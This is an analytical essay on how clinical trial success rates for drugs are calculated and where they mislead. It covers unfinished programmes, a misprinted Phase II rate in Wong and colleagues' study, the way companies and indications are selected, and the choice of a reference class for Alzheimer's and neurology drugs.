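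Nobody could know in 2015 how many of the unfinished programmes would succeed. If all of them failed, the likelihood for this group would be 12.0%, and if all of them succeeded, it would be 32.0%. Wong and colleagues report a standard error of 0.6 points for their 15.0%, but it measures only sampling error and not the uncertainty about the unfinished fifth of the programmes.

The same table gives a 19.5% likelihood of approval from Phase II, which is 591 divided by all 3,037 programmes. This counts the 420 programmes still in Phase III as if they had failed. Excluding them, as in the Phase I figure, would give 22.6%.

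Wong and colleagues also report phase-by-phase rates for the same disease group, using only trials from 2005 to 2015. The rates are 40.7%, 30.2% and 51.1%, which multiply to 6.3%. Converting both sets of rates into counts shows what changed.

| Phase | Stops, path by path | Stops, phase by phase | Advances, path by path | Advances, phase by phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1,320 | 1,318 | 3,604 | 905 |
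| Phase II | 1,461 | 1,460 | 1,576 | 632 |
| Phase III | 565 | 565 | 591 | 591 |

The two counts have the same stops and the same Phase III figures, to within rounding. They differ only in about 2,700 extra advances from Phase I and 940 from Phase II. Some of these programmes may have had real trials before 2005, which the second count leaves out. That can explain only a little of the difference, because the shorter period lowers the phase-by-phase likelihood across all areas only from 6.9% to 5.7%. Most of the extra advances must therefore be inferred passes.

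The inferred passes are especially doubtful for Alzheimer's disease. Gray and colleagues complained that sponsors commonly took Alzheimer's drugs into Phase III without Phase II clinical data. The path-by-path method counts each of those drugs as passing Phase II, which it skipped, and then as failing Phase III. The 51.9% rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a drug in an actual Phase II trial will advance.

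BIO's rates for 2006–2015 are a useful check because BIO counted phase by phase. Pooling its neurology and psychiatry rows gives 57.8% for Phase I, 28.1% for Phase II and 48.1% from Phase III to approval. With the same counting method, Wong and colleagues' rates for the last two are similar, at 30.2% and 51.1%, but the Phase I rates still differ by 17 points. One likely reason is that Wong and colleagues count a year without news after Phase I as a stop, while BIO may never record a failure that no company mentions.

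### A misprinted Phase II rate

The 58.3% quoted earlier as Wong and colleagues' Phase II rate for all areas is a misprint. The correct figure is 48.6%.

The error shows in the article's table. An overall rate has to be the average of the area rates, weighted by the number of programmes in each area. Oncology accounts for 6,533 of the 21,180 programmes that left Phase II, and only 32.7% of the oncology programmes advanced. Multiplying the number of programmes in each of the nine areas by that area's rate, then adding the results, gives about 10,290 advances, or 48.6% of the 21,180 programmes.

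The wrong Phase II rate in the all-area row, 58.3%, seems to have come from the infectious disease row, which has the same rate and the same likelihood of approval from Phase II, 35.1%. The all-area row's standard errors for these two figures, 2.3 and 2.2 points, are the same as those in the ophthalmology row, which is based on 461 programmes. With 21,180 programmes, the standard error of the Phase II rate should be about 0.3 points. The row for all areas except oncology has a similar fault, giving 27.3% as both the Phase II rate and the likelihood of approval from Phase II. Adding up those eight areas gives a Phase II rate of 55.7%.

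The headline 13.8% is unaffected. Rebuilding the all-area count the same way as the central nervous system count gives 13.8% if the Phase II rate is 48.6%, and 14.7% if it is 58.3%.

Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Corrigendum*, acknowledge errors in the Phase II columns and blame a formatting problem in Excel. They say that the tables have been corrected, but the notice does not include the right numbers, and the copy of the article in the US National Library of Medicine's online archive still has the wrong ones. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, a study of drug development costs by Wouters, McKee and Luyten, supports the correction. It gives Wong and colleagues' likelihood of approval from Phase II as 21.0%, not 35.1%. The rebuilt count gives the same rate, with about 4,440 approvals out of 21,180.

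Wouters and colleagues account for failed drugs by dividing what a company spent in each phase by the chance of approval from that phase. At the misprinted rate of 35.1%, each approval has to pay for 2.8 Phase II programmes, and at the correct rate of 21.0% it has to pay for 4.8. Their paper first put the median cost of a new drug at $985.3 million, and the version corrected in September 2022 puts it at $1,141.7 million. The review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* quotes the earlier estimate. The all-area rate is very probably what changed, because the medians for nervous system drugs and for cancer drugs are identical in both versions and were calculated from area rates that had no error.

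Two of Wong and colleagues' own findings also depend on the misprint. They report that the Phase II rate is lower for lead indications (55.9%) than for all indications, and suggest how a company's choice of diseases might cause this. But the rate for lead indications is higher than the corrected rate for all indications, which is 48.6%. They also report that drugs for rare diseases do worse in Phase II, with a rate of 48.8%, but this is almost the same as the corrected rate.

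The earlier warning against mixing sources still holds, though the effect is smaller. Replacing BIO's 2021 Phase II rate with 48.6% gives a likelihood of approval of 13.2%, not the 15.9% given earlier, compared with BIO's own figure of 7.9%.

### What unfinished programmes do to a trend

When a count stops on a fixed date, some programmes are still in the middle of a phase. If the count records a failure only after a set period of silence, this distorts the figures for the most recent years, because advances are recorded as soon as the next trial begins, while failures are recorded only when that period ends.

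Suppose 100 Phase II trials end every year, spread evenly, and 30 of the drugs advance, each six months after its trial ends. The other 70 fail, and each failure becomes visible 18 months (about 540 days) after the trial ends. An analyst who looks at the last three years of data sees all 30 advances and all 70 failures from the oldest year, all 30 advances but only 35 failures from the middle year, and 15 advances and no failures from the latest year. The analyst measures a rate of 75 out of 180, or 42%, although the true rate was 30% in every year.

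Wong and colleagues acknowledge this boundary effect in their results and say that their 2015 figure very likely overstates the success rate. Their abstract reports, without this caveat, that the success rate of cancer drugs improved from 1.7% in 2012 to 2.5% in 2014 and 8.3% in 2015. The rate more than triples in the final year of the series, as the boundary effect would lead us to expect.

The distortion should also affect years before 2015. Because the limit is 900 days and the data end in October 2015, a Phase III programme cannot be counted as a failure for lack of later activity if its last trial ended after mid-May 2013. Wong and colleagues find that the rate for all drugs fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then recovered, and they suggest biomarkers and new cancer immunotherapies as possible causes of the recovery. Some of it may be real, since nivolumab, one of the immunotherapies,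 won five approvals in various markets between July 2014 and June 2015. But the rate began to rise at about the time failures started to go missing from the count.

Leaving out unfinished programmes can also push a rate down. Wong and colleagues found that Phase II trials of drugs that went no further ended about eight months sooner than trials of drugs that advanced. When the number of programmes is growing, a count of only those that have left the phase will include too many that left quickly, and in Phase II those are mostly failures.

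The remedy is to group programmes into cohorts by the year they entered a phase, and to give every cohort the same amount of time to advance. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier?*, did this with 50,150 projects, each a compound paired with a disease. For each phase and starting year, they calculated the share of projects that reached the next phase within four years. Their data ran to 2017, so the last starting year they could use was 2013. A 2015 cohort would have had only two years to advance, so its transition rate would have been understated.

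When every cohort was followed for the same length of time, failure rates were lower for 2010–2013 than for 2000–2009, though still higher than in the 1990s. The improvement was statistically significant in every phase except Phase III. This is some evidence that the recovery in Wong and colleagues' series was not wholly an artefact. But it conflicts with the falling Phase I success rate in Biomedtracker's records. Because the databases differ as well as the methods, the cohort design can't show which is right.

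Pammolli and colleagues' method is also biased, though probably against their finding. If a project's next phase is missing from the records but a later one is present, they count the project as having advanced, with no time limit. Older cohorts had many more years to benefit from this rule.

The four-year limit also makes the Phase III rate too low to use as a forecast. Wong and colleagues put the median length of a Phase III trial at 3.8 years, so many drugs that eventually succeed will miss the deadline. The rate is still fair for comparing one year with another, as long as trials have not become faster or slower.

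Following every programme to its end would avoid the problem but take many years. The median time in the clinic is 5.9 to 7.2 years for diseases other than cancer and 13.1 years for cancer. Many programmes for cancer drugs that entered Phase I in 2010 would still have been running in 2023, and by then quite different kinds of drugs were entering trials.

### Questions to ask of a quoted rate

A success rate depends on whether it counts drugs or programmes, where a programme is one drug tested against one disease. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, its success rate is 20% by programme and 100% by drug. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) counted drugs in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. They divided the number of new drugs that the FDA approved for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022 by the number of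 active ingredients those companies had in trials, and reported an average of 14.3%. A drug's later approvals for other diseases do not raise this figure. They give that as a possible reason why AbbVie, whose arthritis drug Humira is approved for a dozen adult and childhood conditions, had the lowest rate, 8.1%.

Wong and colleagues define a programme as one drug for one disease, but describe their algorithm as tracing each combination of drug, disease and sponsor. They may therefore count a drug twice if two companies test it for the same disease.

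The 14.3% reported by Schuhmacher and colleagues is the simple average of 18 company rates, so Eisai, with 38 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Dividing all 274 approvals by all 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%. Studies also differ in which approvals they count. Schuhmacher and colleagues count FDA approvals, whereas Wong and colleagues count approval in at least one country, which is easier to get.

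**What happened to the unfinished programmes?** The sources give four different answers.

| Source | Unit | Denominator | Unfinished programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | drug for one disease | recorded exits from each phase | left out |
| Wong and colleagues, path by path | drug for one disease | recorded and inferred programmes | left out, but ended after 360, 540 or 900 days of silence |
| Pammolli and colleagues | drug for one disease | entries to a phase in one year | failures after four years |
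| Schuhmacher and colleagues | active ingredient | every ingredient in trials | counted as not approved |

Schuhmacher and colleagues call their ratio unbiased, but it counts a drug that entered Phase I in 2021 against its company, even though the drug had almost no chance of approval by 2022. In the other direction, some drugs approved in 2006 or 2007 had passed their early trials before the study began, so the count leaves out the riskiest part of their development. They acknowledge that they could not correct for trials that overlapped the start or end of the period.

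If a source does not explain its method, a quick test is to multiply its phase rates together and compare the product with the quoted likelihood of approval. If they match, the source probably counted phase by phase. If the product is clearly higher, either the source left unfinished programmes out of the denominator or one of its rates is wrong. Adding up the therapeutic-area rows, where the source prints them, will often show which.

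## Checking which programmes the data leave out

A rate can be calculated correctly and still be misleading, because some failed programmes never reach the database. Analysts also choose which sponsors, diseases and kinds of product to include, and some of those choices change the rate by more than it differs between two therapeutic areas.

### Failures that nobody announced

BIO's Phase I rate fell from 63.2% to 52.0%, probably in part because analysts found more of the failures that companies do not announce. Some failures are probably still missing from the data, which would make even the newer rate too high.

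A Phase I rate of 52.0% means that 52 programmes advance for every 48 recorded as stopped. If a quarter of all stops still go unrecorded, the true number of stops is 64, which lowers the Phase I rate to 44.8% and the likelihood of approval from 7.9% to 6.8%. If half go unrecorded, the figures are 35.1% and 5.3%. The rates for later phases do not change, so the problem does not affect forecasts for programmes already in Phase II.

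The records miss some successes too. In 2006–2015, BIO counted 3,582 programmes leaving Phase I, of which about 2,260 advanced, and 3,862 leaving Phase II. So about 1,600 more programmes left Phase II than were recorded entering it from Phase I. (Some were already in Phase II when the count began, but a similar number were presumably still there when it ended.) Many of the 1,600 must have been second uses of drugs that already had safety data. Others probably passed a Phase I trial that the sponsor did not disclose, and leaving out those passes lowers the recorded success rate. That rate is probably still too high, but by less than the missing failures alone would suggest.

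*Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014), the *Nature Biotechnology* article behind the first Biomedtracker count, warns that Biomedtracker's analysts could not date suspensions precisely enough to compare success rates between years. The steepest fall in Phase I success appears in the three-year rates that Chancellor calculated from later records in the same database. The dating may have improved since 2014, but some of the change between those short periods may only reflect when an analyst noticed that a programme had stopped reporting progress.

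For a new Phase I programme, a forecaster can sensibly treat the most recent Phase I rate as a ceiling. In a few days, the forecaster can also estimate the share of stopped programmes that were never announced. This involves taking 50 Phase I trials in the relevant area from ClinicalTrials.gov that ended at least three years ago and led to no later trial, then searching for any announcement that the sponsor had stopped. If the search finds no announcement for 15 of them, about 30% of stops in that area go unannounced. The estimate will be rough, because Schuhmacher and colleagues found that sponsors often cut their Phase I entries to the minimum to keep information from competitors.

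### Large companies and everyone else

Early studies of success rates covered a few large companies. Hay and colleagues compared their own work with a study of 50 companies by DiMasi and colleagues, who found a 19% likelihood of approval for 1993–2009. The comparable figure for all 835 companies in Biomedtracker was 15.3%. (Both figures count only each drug's most advanced disease.)

Part of the gap comes from licensing. When DiMasi and colleagues looked only at drugs the companies had invented themselves, the rate was 16%. A large company that licenses a drug in Phase II gets one that has already passed Phase I elsewhere, and it can choose among many. The drugs it turns down, and those that fail before anyone offers them for sale, stay on the small companies' records.

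Schuhmacher and colleagues' 14.3% for 18 leading companies has the same problem to a greater degree. They report that 65% of the new drugs that FDA approved for large companies in 2015–2021 came from outside. They also included only companies that had existed throughout the 17 years and had shown consistently successful research, and choosing companies partly for their success raises the success rate. They had to leave out both Merck & Co. and the unrelated German company Merck KGaA because the two could not be reliably distinguished in the registry. The 14.3% is a reasonable benchmark only for companies like those 18, although they suggest it could serve for the whole industry.

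A database that covers every company can still make large companies look more successful than they were. Hay and colleagues recorded each drug's owner at the end of their study period, and where two companies shared a programme equally, they generally assigned it to the larger. If a small company took a drug through Phase II and then licensed it to a large one, the drug therefore counts as the large company's. Comparisons of large and small sponsors should classify each programme by the company running it when the phase began.

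Most counts also leave out trials that universities, hospitals and public bodies run. BIO excluded trials led by investigators rather than companies, as did Hay and colleagues. Non-industry sponsors accounted for 65.3% of the 406,038 entries in Wong and colleagues' data, but the headline success rate of 13.8% covers industry programmes only. Knowledge Portal, a site that reviews research on medical innovation, found that industry data dominate the literature on success rates.

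Industry and publicly funded sponsors get different results. *Treatment Success in Cancer*, a systematic review, compared 40 Phase III cancer trials by GlaxoSmithKline with 77 by a publicly funded Canadian group, all from 1980 to 2010. The new treatment did significantly better in 42% of the company's trials and 25% of the public group's. Investigators judged the new treatment superior in 80% of the company's trials and 44% of the public group's. This gap is much wider, which suggests that the company's investigators were also readier to call a result a success. The review covers only one sponsor of each kind and its margins of error are wide, so it can't provide a general correction for industry rates. But it suggests that an industry rate is too optimistic for a publicly funded cancer programme.

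Wong and colleagues found that the success rate was 11.3 percentage points higher for industry programmes with a non-industry partner. Universities may improve the programmes they join, or they may prefer to join promising ones, and the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Biomedtracker follows development in the United States, so Hay and colleagues counted the diabetes drug vildagliptin as suspended, although European regulators had approved it. Such cases are rare, and they make the success rate slightly lower than it would be if European approvals counted.

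### One drug, several diseases

Lead indications, the diseases for which drugs are furthest along, have higher rates than all indications taken together. The rates are 15.3% and 10.4% in Hay and colleagues' data, and 21.6% and 13.8% in Wong and colleagues'. The gap is larger in cancer, where companies test the same drug against many tumours. Hay and colleagues found 13.2% for lead indications and 6.7% for all, though one sentence of their article swaps the two figures. Wong and colleagues found 11.4% and 3.4%.

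Biomedtracker's lead label doesn't always mark a company's first choice of disease. If the lead programme fails while the same drug is still in trials for another disease, Biomedtracker makes the other disease the lead and counts the failure in the non-lead group. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't establish that a company's first choice has a better chance than its later choices.

Moving the "lead" label to a drug's more successful programme can create a large gap in approval rates between lead programmes and the others, even if all had the same chance at the start. Suppose 100 drugs each enter trials for two diseases, and each of the 200 programmes has an independent 10% chance of approval. On average, 81 drugs fail in both diseases, 18 succeed in one and 1 succeeds in both. If the label always moves to the more successful programme, the approval rate is 19% for lead programmes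 and 1% for the others.

Hay and colleagues point out this selection effect. They also think some of the gap is real, because companies often begin with the disease where the scientific case is strongest and the patients are most alike. Both explanations probably hold. In Phase III, 67.6% of lead programmes and 46.2% of non-lead programmes advanced to filing, but the published figures do not show how much of that difference existed before the labels moved. Moving the labels does not affect the rate for all indications, because it only shifts failures from one group to the other.

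The lead rate estimates the chance that a drug will win approval for any disease. A forecaster asking whether a drug will win approval for epilepsy should start from the rate for all indications. If epilepsy is the first disease the company chose, a somewhat higher estimate may be justified, but not one as high as the lead rate, which includes diseases that became the lead indication after the first choice failed.

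### New versions of old drugs

Besides new substances, companies develop slow-release tablets, new combinations of approved drugs, and biosimilars, which are close copies of approved biological medicines. In BIO's 2021 report, reformulated drugs and biosimilars made up 576 of the 1,316 approvals, or 44%.

These products succeed more often because their makers already know that the active ingredient works. BIO's 2016 report lists their rates separately as "non-NME". An NME, or new molecular entity, is usually a small molecule that FDA has not approved before. The last two rows of the table are calculated from BIO's counts.

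| Programmes, 2006–2015 | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Filing | Likelihood of approval from Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New molecular entities | 61.3% | 26.5% | 48.7% | 78.0% | 6.2% |
| Biologics | 66.0% | 34.4% | 57.2% | 88.4% | 11.5% |
| Vaccines | 66.3% | 32.9% | 74.3% | 100.0% | 16.2% |
| Reformulations and combinations | 70.1% | 48.3% | 73.9% | 90.4% | 22.6% |
| All programmes | 63.2% | 30.7% | 58.1% | 85.3% | 9.6% |
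| All except reformulations and combinations | 62.5% | 28.6% | 52.3% | 82.1% | 7.7% |
| Reformulations and combinations as a share of exits | 9% | 11% | 27% | 39% | – |

Reformulations and combinations account for 9% of exits from Phase I but 39% of exits from filing, because many of them start in Phase II or Phase III. Each phase's transition rate therefore describes a different mix of programmes. Excluding reformulations and combinations lowers the likelihood of approval from Phase I from 9.6% to 7.7%. The Phase III transition rate falls by almost six percentage points, while the Phase I transition rate hardly changes.

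Someone forecasting a new small molecule in Phase III should therefore start from 48.7% rather than 58.1%, and someone forecasting a new tablet form of an approved drug should start from 73.9%. Dowden and Munro count only substances never before used as medicines, so their rates suit new drugs without adjustment. A forecaster can't make the same correction exactly to BIO's rate for a single therapeutic area, because the area tables do not separate the product types.

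### Drugs that companies drop for business reasons

BIO counts a programme as suspended whether the drug failed or the company ran out of money. This works for forecasting whether a programme will advance, but it understates how often drugs work.

Several analysts have sorted failures by cause. *Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011) used records from 16 companies that accounted for about 60% of the world's spending on drug research. Hay and colleagues classified 359 programmes that stopped in Phase III. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) gives the count for 2013–2015 described earlier. Clinical Trials Arena reported a count by the data company GlobalData that covers trials instead of drugs.

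| Source | Cases | Years | Efficacy | Safety | Business or strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowsmith | 87 Phase II failures with a stated reason | 2008–2010 | 51% | 19% | 29% |
| Hay and colleagues | 359 programmes that stopped in Phase III | 2003–2011 | 54% | 9% | 18% |
| Harrison | 174 failures with a stated reason, Phase II to filing | 2013–2015 | 52% | 24% | 21% |
| Clinical Trials Arena | trials that ended early | 2010–2021 | 7.3% | – | 3.6% |

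(Hay and colleagues found no public reason for the remaining 19%.)

In the first three counts, about half of failures were for lack of efficacy and about 20% to 30% were for business reasons. In the fourth, by contrast, the largest single cause was low accrual (failure to recruit enough patients), at 25.4%.

In the newest analysis, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2025, Heather Bowling, Arianna Cocucci, Emily Koo and Richard Harrison examined 3,180 Phase II and Phase III trials that sponsors had terminated between 2013 and 2023. Harrison also made the 2013–2015 count. The team sorted the trials with software from Epistemic AI, where Bowling works, and the company summarised the results in a press release (Epistemic AI, 2026). The late-stage termination rate doubled over the period, from 11% to 22%. Safety and operational problems stayed about as common. Most of the increase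 came from strategic and business decisions, such as mergers and changes in company priorities, which overtook lack of efficacy as the leading cause.

This seems to contradict Harrison's earlier result, but the two studies count different things. A terminated trial is one that the sponsor stopped before its planned end, whereas many drugs fail for lack of efficacy in trials that run to the end and miss their main goal. A count of terminations therefore leaves out many efficacy failures. It can show that business terminations have become more common, but not that business reasons have become the main cause of drug failure. Other data support the rise in business terminations. Phesi, an analytics company, found that sponsors terminated 31% of Phase II trials in 2024, against an average of 20% before the pandemic, according to SelectScience's *Breast cancer tops most-studied diseases list for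 fourth year*. Fierce Biotech's *Phase 2 attrition jumps amid widespread scale-back in overall clinical trial activity* linked an earlier rise, to 28%, to a wave of cuts in company pipelines.

If sponsors now cut more programmes for financial reasons than they did in the 2010s, a base rate from 2011–2020 will be somewhat too high for a programme that starts today. The size of the error is unknown because one terminated trial doesn't always end a programme.

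The opposite correction is simpler. It estimates the chance that a Phase II drug would advance if companies dropped none for business reasons. Removing 29% of the stops in BIO's 2021 figures, the share Arrowsmith attributes to business reasons, leaves 28.9 advances and 50.5 stops per 100 programmes, a rate of 36.4%. This assumes that the drugs dropped for business reasons were as good as the rest. They were probably worse on average, since a company short of money drops its least promising drugs first, so the true rate is likely between 28.9% and 36.4%.

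Sponsors who stop a trial listed on ClinicalTrials.gov must give a reason in their own words, according to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory's description of a project that mined those statements. Anyone building a dataset can read these reasons, but an outsider has no way to tell whether a sponsor wrote "business decision" after seeing disappointing data.

Definitions can also hide why a drug failed. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* separates medical failures, where the drug was unsafe or missed its main endpoint, from commercial failures. This distinction is clearer than most, but the paper counts any drug with no further development for two years as a commercial failure. A drug that a company quietly shelved after poor results would therefore be misclassified.

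### Why rare diseases have such different rates

BIO's 2021 report gives rare diseases a 17.0% likelihood of approval from Phase I, compared with 7.9% for all programmes. Wong and colleagues give 6.2%, less than half their figure for all programmes, or 13.6% when cancer programmes are excluded. The two sources count different programmes as rare-disease programmes, and they also calculate the likelihood differently.

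Hay and colleagues grouped drugs by the FDA's orphan designation, which brings financial incentives for drugs against diseases with fewer than 200,000 US patients. They found a likelihood of approval of 32.9% for orphan drugs, but they warn that the figure is biased. Companies can apply for the designation at any time, and 63% of the drugs received it in Phase II or later, so the orphan label, like the lead label, partly depends on how far a drug got. Companies had usually not yet applied for drugs that failed in Phase I, so those failures were rarely counted in the group's rate.

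For its 2016 report, BIO fixed this by classifying the disease instead of the drug. It listed every disease for which FDA had ever granted the status, then included every programme against those diseases, whether or not the drug itself had the status. It also removed all cancers. The result was 25.3%, from 521 transitions. The 2021 report's figure of 17.0% uses a newer definition and data from later years, so the fall between the two editions is not reliable evidence of a trend.

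Wong and colleagues took their rare diseases, including cancers, from two public lists, one European and one American. Cancer accounts for 1,245 of their 2,084 rare-disease programmes, or 60%, against 42% of all programmes, and its success rate is very low. They attribute the difference between their rare-disease rate and BIO's 25.3% to cancer and to their path-by-path method. They are right about cancer, but the method is an unlikely explanation because it infers missing passes, which raises a rate, and their rate is lower than BIO's.

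The larger cause is that the rare-disease table counts unfinished programmes as failures. Wong and colleagues' formula for the likelihood of approval leaves these programmes out of the denominator, and their main table uses that formula. The rare-disease table's 6.2% is instead 129 approvals divided by all 2,084 programmes, including about 786 that were still in Phase II or Phase III. Applying the formula to the published counts gives different results.

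| Programmes | Left Phase I | Unfinished later | Approved | Published rate | Rate by the formula | Same formula, common and rare diseases together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases, all | 2,084 | 786 | 129 | 6.2% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Rare diseases except cancer | 839 | 316 | 114 | 13.6% | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| Rare cancers | 1,245 | 468 | 15 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.4% |

(The numbers of unfinished programmes do not add up exactly because the published percentages are rounded.)

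In Wong and colleagues' data, drugs for rare diseases other than cancer succeed about as often as drugs for other diseases. Their finding that orphan drugs have significantly lower success rates comes mostly from the large share of cancers among orphan drugs and from the denominator used.

That removes most of the disagreement about the rate for rare diseases, since 21.8% is close to BIO's 25.3%. The sources still disagree about whether rare diseases do better than others. BIO's rate for them was about twice its 11.9% for all diseases except cancer, while Wong and colleagues find no advantage. The inferred passes may explain this, because they raise the rate most where companies often take an existing drug straight into Phase II for a new disease, which is probably more usual for common diseases. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this is the explanation.

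A forecaster judging a programme for a rare disease outside cancer can use BIO's 17.0%, though success rates may differ greatly between rare diseases with a known genetic cause and those without one. For a rare cancer, the right starting point is a cancer rate. The 6.2% is not a good estimate for either group.

### Who owns the records

The rates from BIO, Chancellor, Hay and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues all come from databases that Citeline now owns, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hay and colleagues used Biomedtracker, which belonged to Sagient Research Systems at the time, to Informa by 2016, and now to Citeline, part of Norstella. Wong and colleagues used Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects, which have also passed from Informa to Citeline.

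Some of the people who calculated the rates had an interest in the subject. Two of the five people who wrote the 2014 article worked for Biomedtracker and two for BIO, the industry's trade association. Chancellor's paper advertises Citeline's tool for estimating success rates. These ties don't show that any figure is wrong, and it isn't obvious which way they would bias the rates, since a low rate supports the industry's case that drugs are expensive to develop and a high one attracts investors.

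Outsiders can check part of the work using ClinicalTrials.gov, which lists trials, when they ended and why sponsors stopped them, and the FDA's published approvals. Schuhmacher and colleagues used only these sources, so anyone can repeat their count, but they caution that sponsors fill in the registry and nobody outside validates the entries.

The decision that matters most to a transition rate is when to count a programme as stopped, and outsiders can't check it without a subscription. Biomedtracker's analysts marked a programme as suspended when they had conclusive evidence that the company had given up, or when it had not resumed contact with regulators for several years. Neither BIO report lists these programmes. A reader who doubts the rate for a small area, such as urology with its 52 Phase II transitions, can rebuild it by hand from the registry in a few days, but this is hardly practical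 for the 1,416 in oncology.

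## Choosing a reference class: the case of neurology

Suppose a small company has just started a Phase II trial of a tablet for early Alzheimer's disease, and you want to know the chance that the drug will reach Phase III. BIO's 2021 report gives 28.9% for all drugs and 26.8% for neurology drugs, the latter from 504 transitions. For Alzheimer's drugs, *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* gives 8% for 2002 to 2012. Using the neurology rate instead of the rate for all drugs hardly changes the forecast, but using the Alzheimer's rate cuts it by more than two-thirds. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the 8% is a good estimate and still applies.

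### Neurology's record

Neurology does worse than medicine as a whole at every stage.

| Stage | Neurology, 2006–2015 | Neurology, 2011–2020 | All areas, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59.1% | 47.7% | 52.0% |
| Phase II | 29.7% | 26.8% | 28.9% |
| Phase III | 57.4% | 53.1% | 57.8% |
| Filing | 83.2% | 86.7% | 90.6% |
| Likelihood of approval from Phase I | 8.4% | 5.9% | 7.9% |

In *Witness Testimony*, BIO executive Cartier Esham (2021) told a committee of the US Congress that neurology ranked 14th of 16 disease categories in Phase III, which lowered its overall rate. Esham's explanation was that companies working on neurodegenerative diseases, in which nerve cells gradually die, often take a drug into late-stage trials because it improved a biomarker, without first showing that patients did better.

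Neurology ranks low in Phase III, but its Phase III rate lowers its likelihood of approval only about as much as its Phase I and Phase II rates do. If neurology had the all-area Phase III rate, its likelihood of approval would rise from 5.9% to 6.4%. The all-area Phase I rate would also raise it to 6.4%, and the all-area Phase II rate would raise it to 6.3%. If sponsors were advancing weak drugs from Phase II, as Esham suggests, neurology should have a high Phase II rate and a low Phase III rate, but both are below average. Esham's explanation may still be right for Alzheimer's disease, which is only part of neurology.

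### Psychiatry, and what "neurology" includes

In BIO's 2006–2015 data, psychiatry did worse than neurology, with a Phase II transition rate of 23.7% and a likelihood of approval of 6.2%. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) gives several reasons, using drugs for the cognitive problems of schizophrenia as the main example. Researchers understand the biology poorly, and rodents may not model it well. Many trials have been too small or have lasted eight weeks or less, and about half of schizophrenia patients don't take their medicine as prescribed.

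Those problems are real, but they don't explain psychiatry's low rank, because it did not last. In Citeline's 2024 update, Chancellor's count for 2014–2023, the likelihood of approval is 8.8% for psychiatry and 5.3% for neurology. Psychiatry had been the lowest area outside cancer, but in the update it is above the all-area figure of 6.7%. Some of the original gap may have been due to chance. Even if the two areas had the same true Phase II rate, samples of 169 psychiatry and 465 neurology transitions would show a gap of six points or more about one time in eight.

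Sources also differ in what they put under "neurology" or "the central nervous system".

| Source | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BIO and Chancellor | Neurology | Neurology only; psychiatry has its own row |
| Wong and colleagues | Central nervous system | Neurology and psychiatry together |
| IQVIA | CNS | Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, epilepsy, migraine and multiple sclerosis, together with schizophrenia, depression, bipolar disorder, anxiety, autism, ADHD, eating disorders, and alcohol and drug abuse |
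| The 2014 Alzheimer's study | Alzheimer's disease | Drugs for memory, behaviour or the disease itself, plus some devices and stem cells |

A combined category can hide opposite trends in the fields it covers. IQVIA's *Two steps forward, one step back* reports that the composite success rate for CNS drugs fell from 13% to 5–6% over the five years to 2022. If success rates for neurology and psychiatry diverged in IQVIA's data as they did in Biomedtracker's, that fall describes neither field well.

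Some drugs are also hard to place. Acadia Pharmaceuticals was testing one for psychosis, a psychiatric symptom, in people with Alzheimer's disease, a neurological illness. The drug missed the main goal of its mid-stage trial in September 2026, according to CP24's *Acadia's Alzheimer's psychosis drug misses main goal of mid-stage study* (2026). One analyst might record that result under neurology and another under psychiatry, a difference that matters most in a small class.

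### Where the 8% comes from

For the 2014 study, Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong searched ClinicalTrials.gov for every Alzheimer's trial registered from 2002 to 2012, excluding trials that only retested an approved drug. They found 413 trials of 244 compounds, with 124 in Phase I, 206 in Phase II and 83 in Phase III. Industry alone paid for 78% of them. Just over half the trials tested treatments meant to slow the disease, and 37% tested drugs meant to temporarily improve memory and thinking.

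They then looked for compounds that appeared in one phase and later in the next. Of the compounds in Phase I, 21 also appeared in Phase II (28%). Of those in Phase II, 14 appeared in Phase III (8%). Of the 54 compounds that had finished Phase III, one was approved (1.8%). It was memantine, a drug that eases symptoms, which the FDA approved in 2003. Dividing one approval by all 244 compounds gives the study's best-known figure, a success rate of 0.4%.

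The size and length of the Phase II trials may explain why so few drugs got through. Phase II trials had 142 patients on average, and Phase III trials had 833. Treatment in trials of drugs meant to slow the disease lasted an average of 48 weeks in Phase II and 91 weeks in Phase III. Alzheimer's patients decline slowly, so a small, short trial can easily miss a modest benefit or show one that isn't there. Sponsors therefore entered Phase III knowing little about whether their drugs worked.

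Still, the 8% differs from a transition rate in BIO's sense because it counts compounds whose Phase II trials were still running. The researchers removed unfinished compounds only from Phase III. If 14 compounds are 8% of the total, about 175 compounds had entered Phase II. The researchers counted about 50 treatments in Phase II in February 2014. If a similar number were unfinished when the main count ended, the rate among compounds that had left Phase II would be 14 out of 125, or 11%.

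A larger problem is that at least 40 of the 54 compounds that finished Phase III had no trial on the Phase II list. Some skipped Phase II, such as rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that went straight into Phase III for Alzheimer's disease on the basis of its diabetes trials. Others probably had Phase II trials that nobody registered, since US law did not require registration until 2007. Counting all 40 as Phase II passes, as the path-by-path method would, gives a Phase II pass rate of 54 out of 215, or 25%.

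| Phase II class | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology, BIO 2021 | 135 of 504 | 26.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease, as published | 14 of about 175 | 8% |
| Alzheimer's disease, without unfinished compounds | 14 of about 125 | 11% |
| Alzheimer's disease, with missing passes filled in | 54 of about 215 | 25% |

The true rate is somewhere between 8% and 25%, but nobody can tell where from the published counts. The 25% is too high because some of those drugs skipped Phase II. Alzheimer's drugs may advance from Phase II only a little less often than other neurology drugs.

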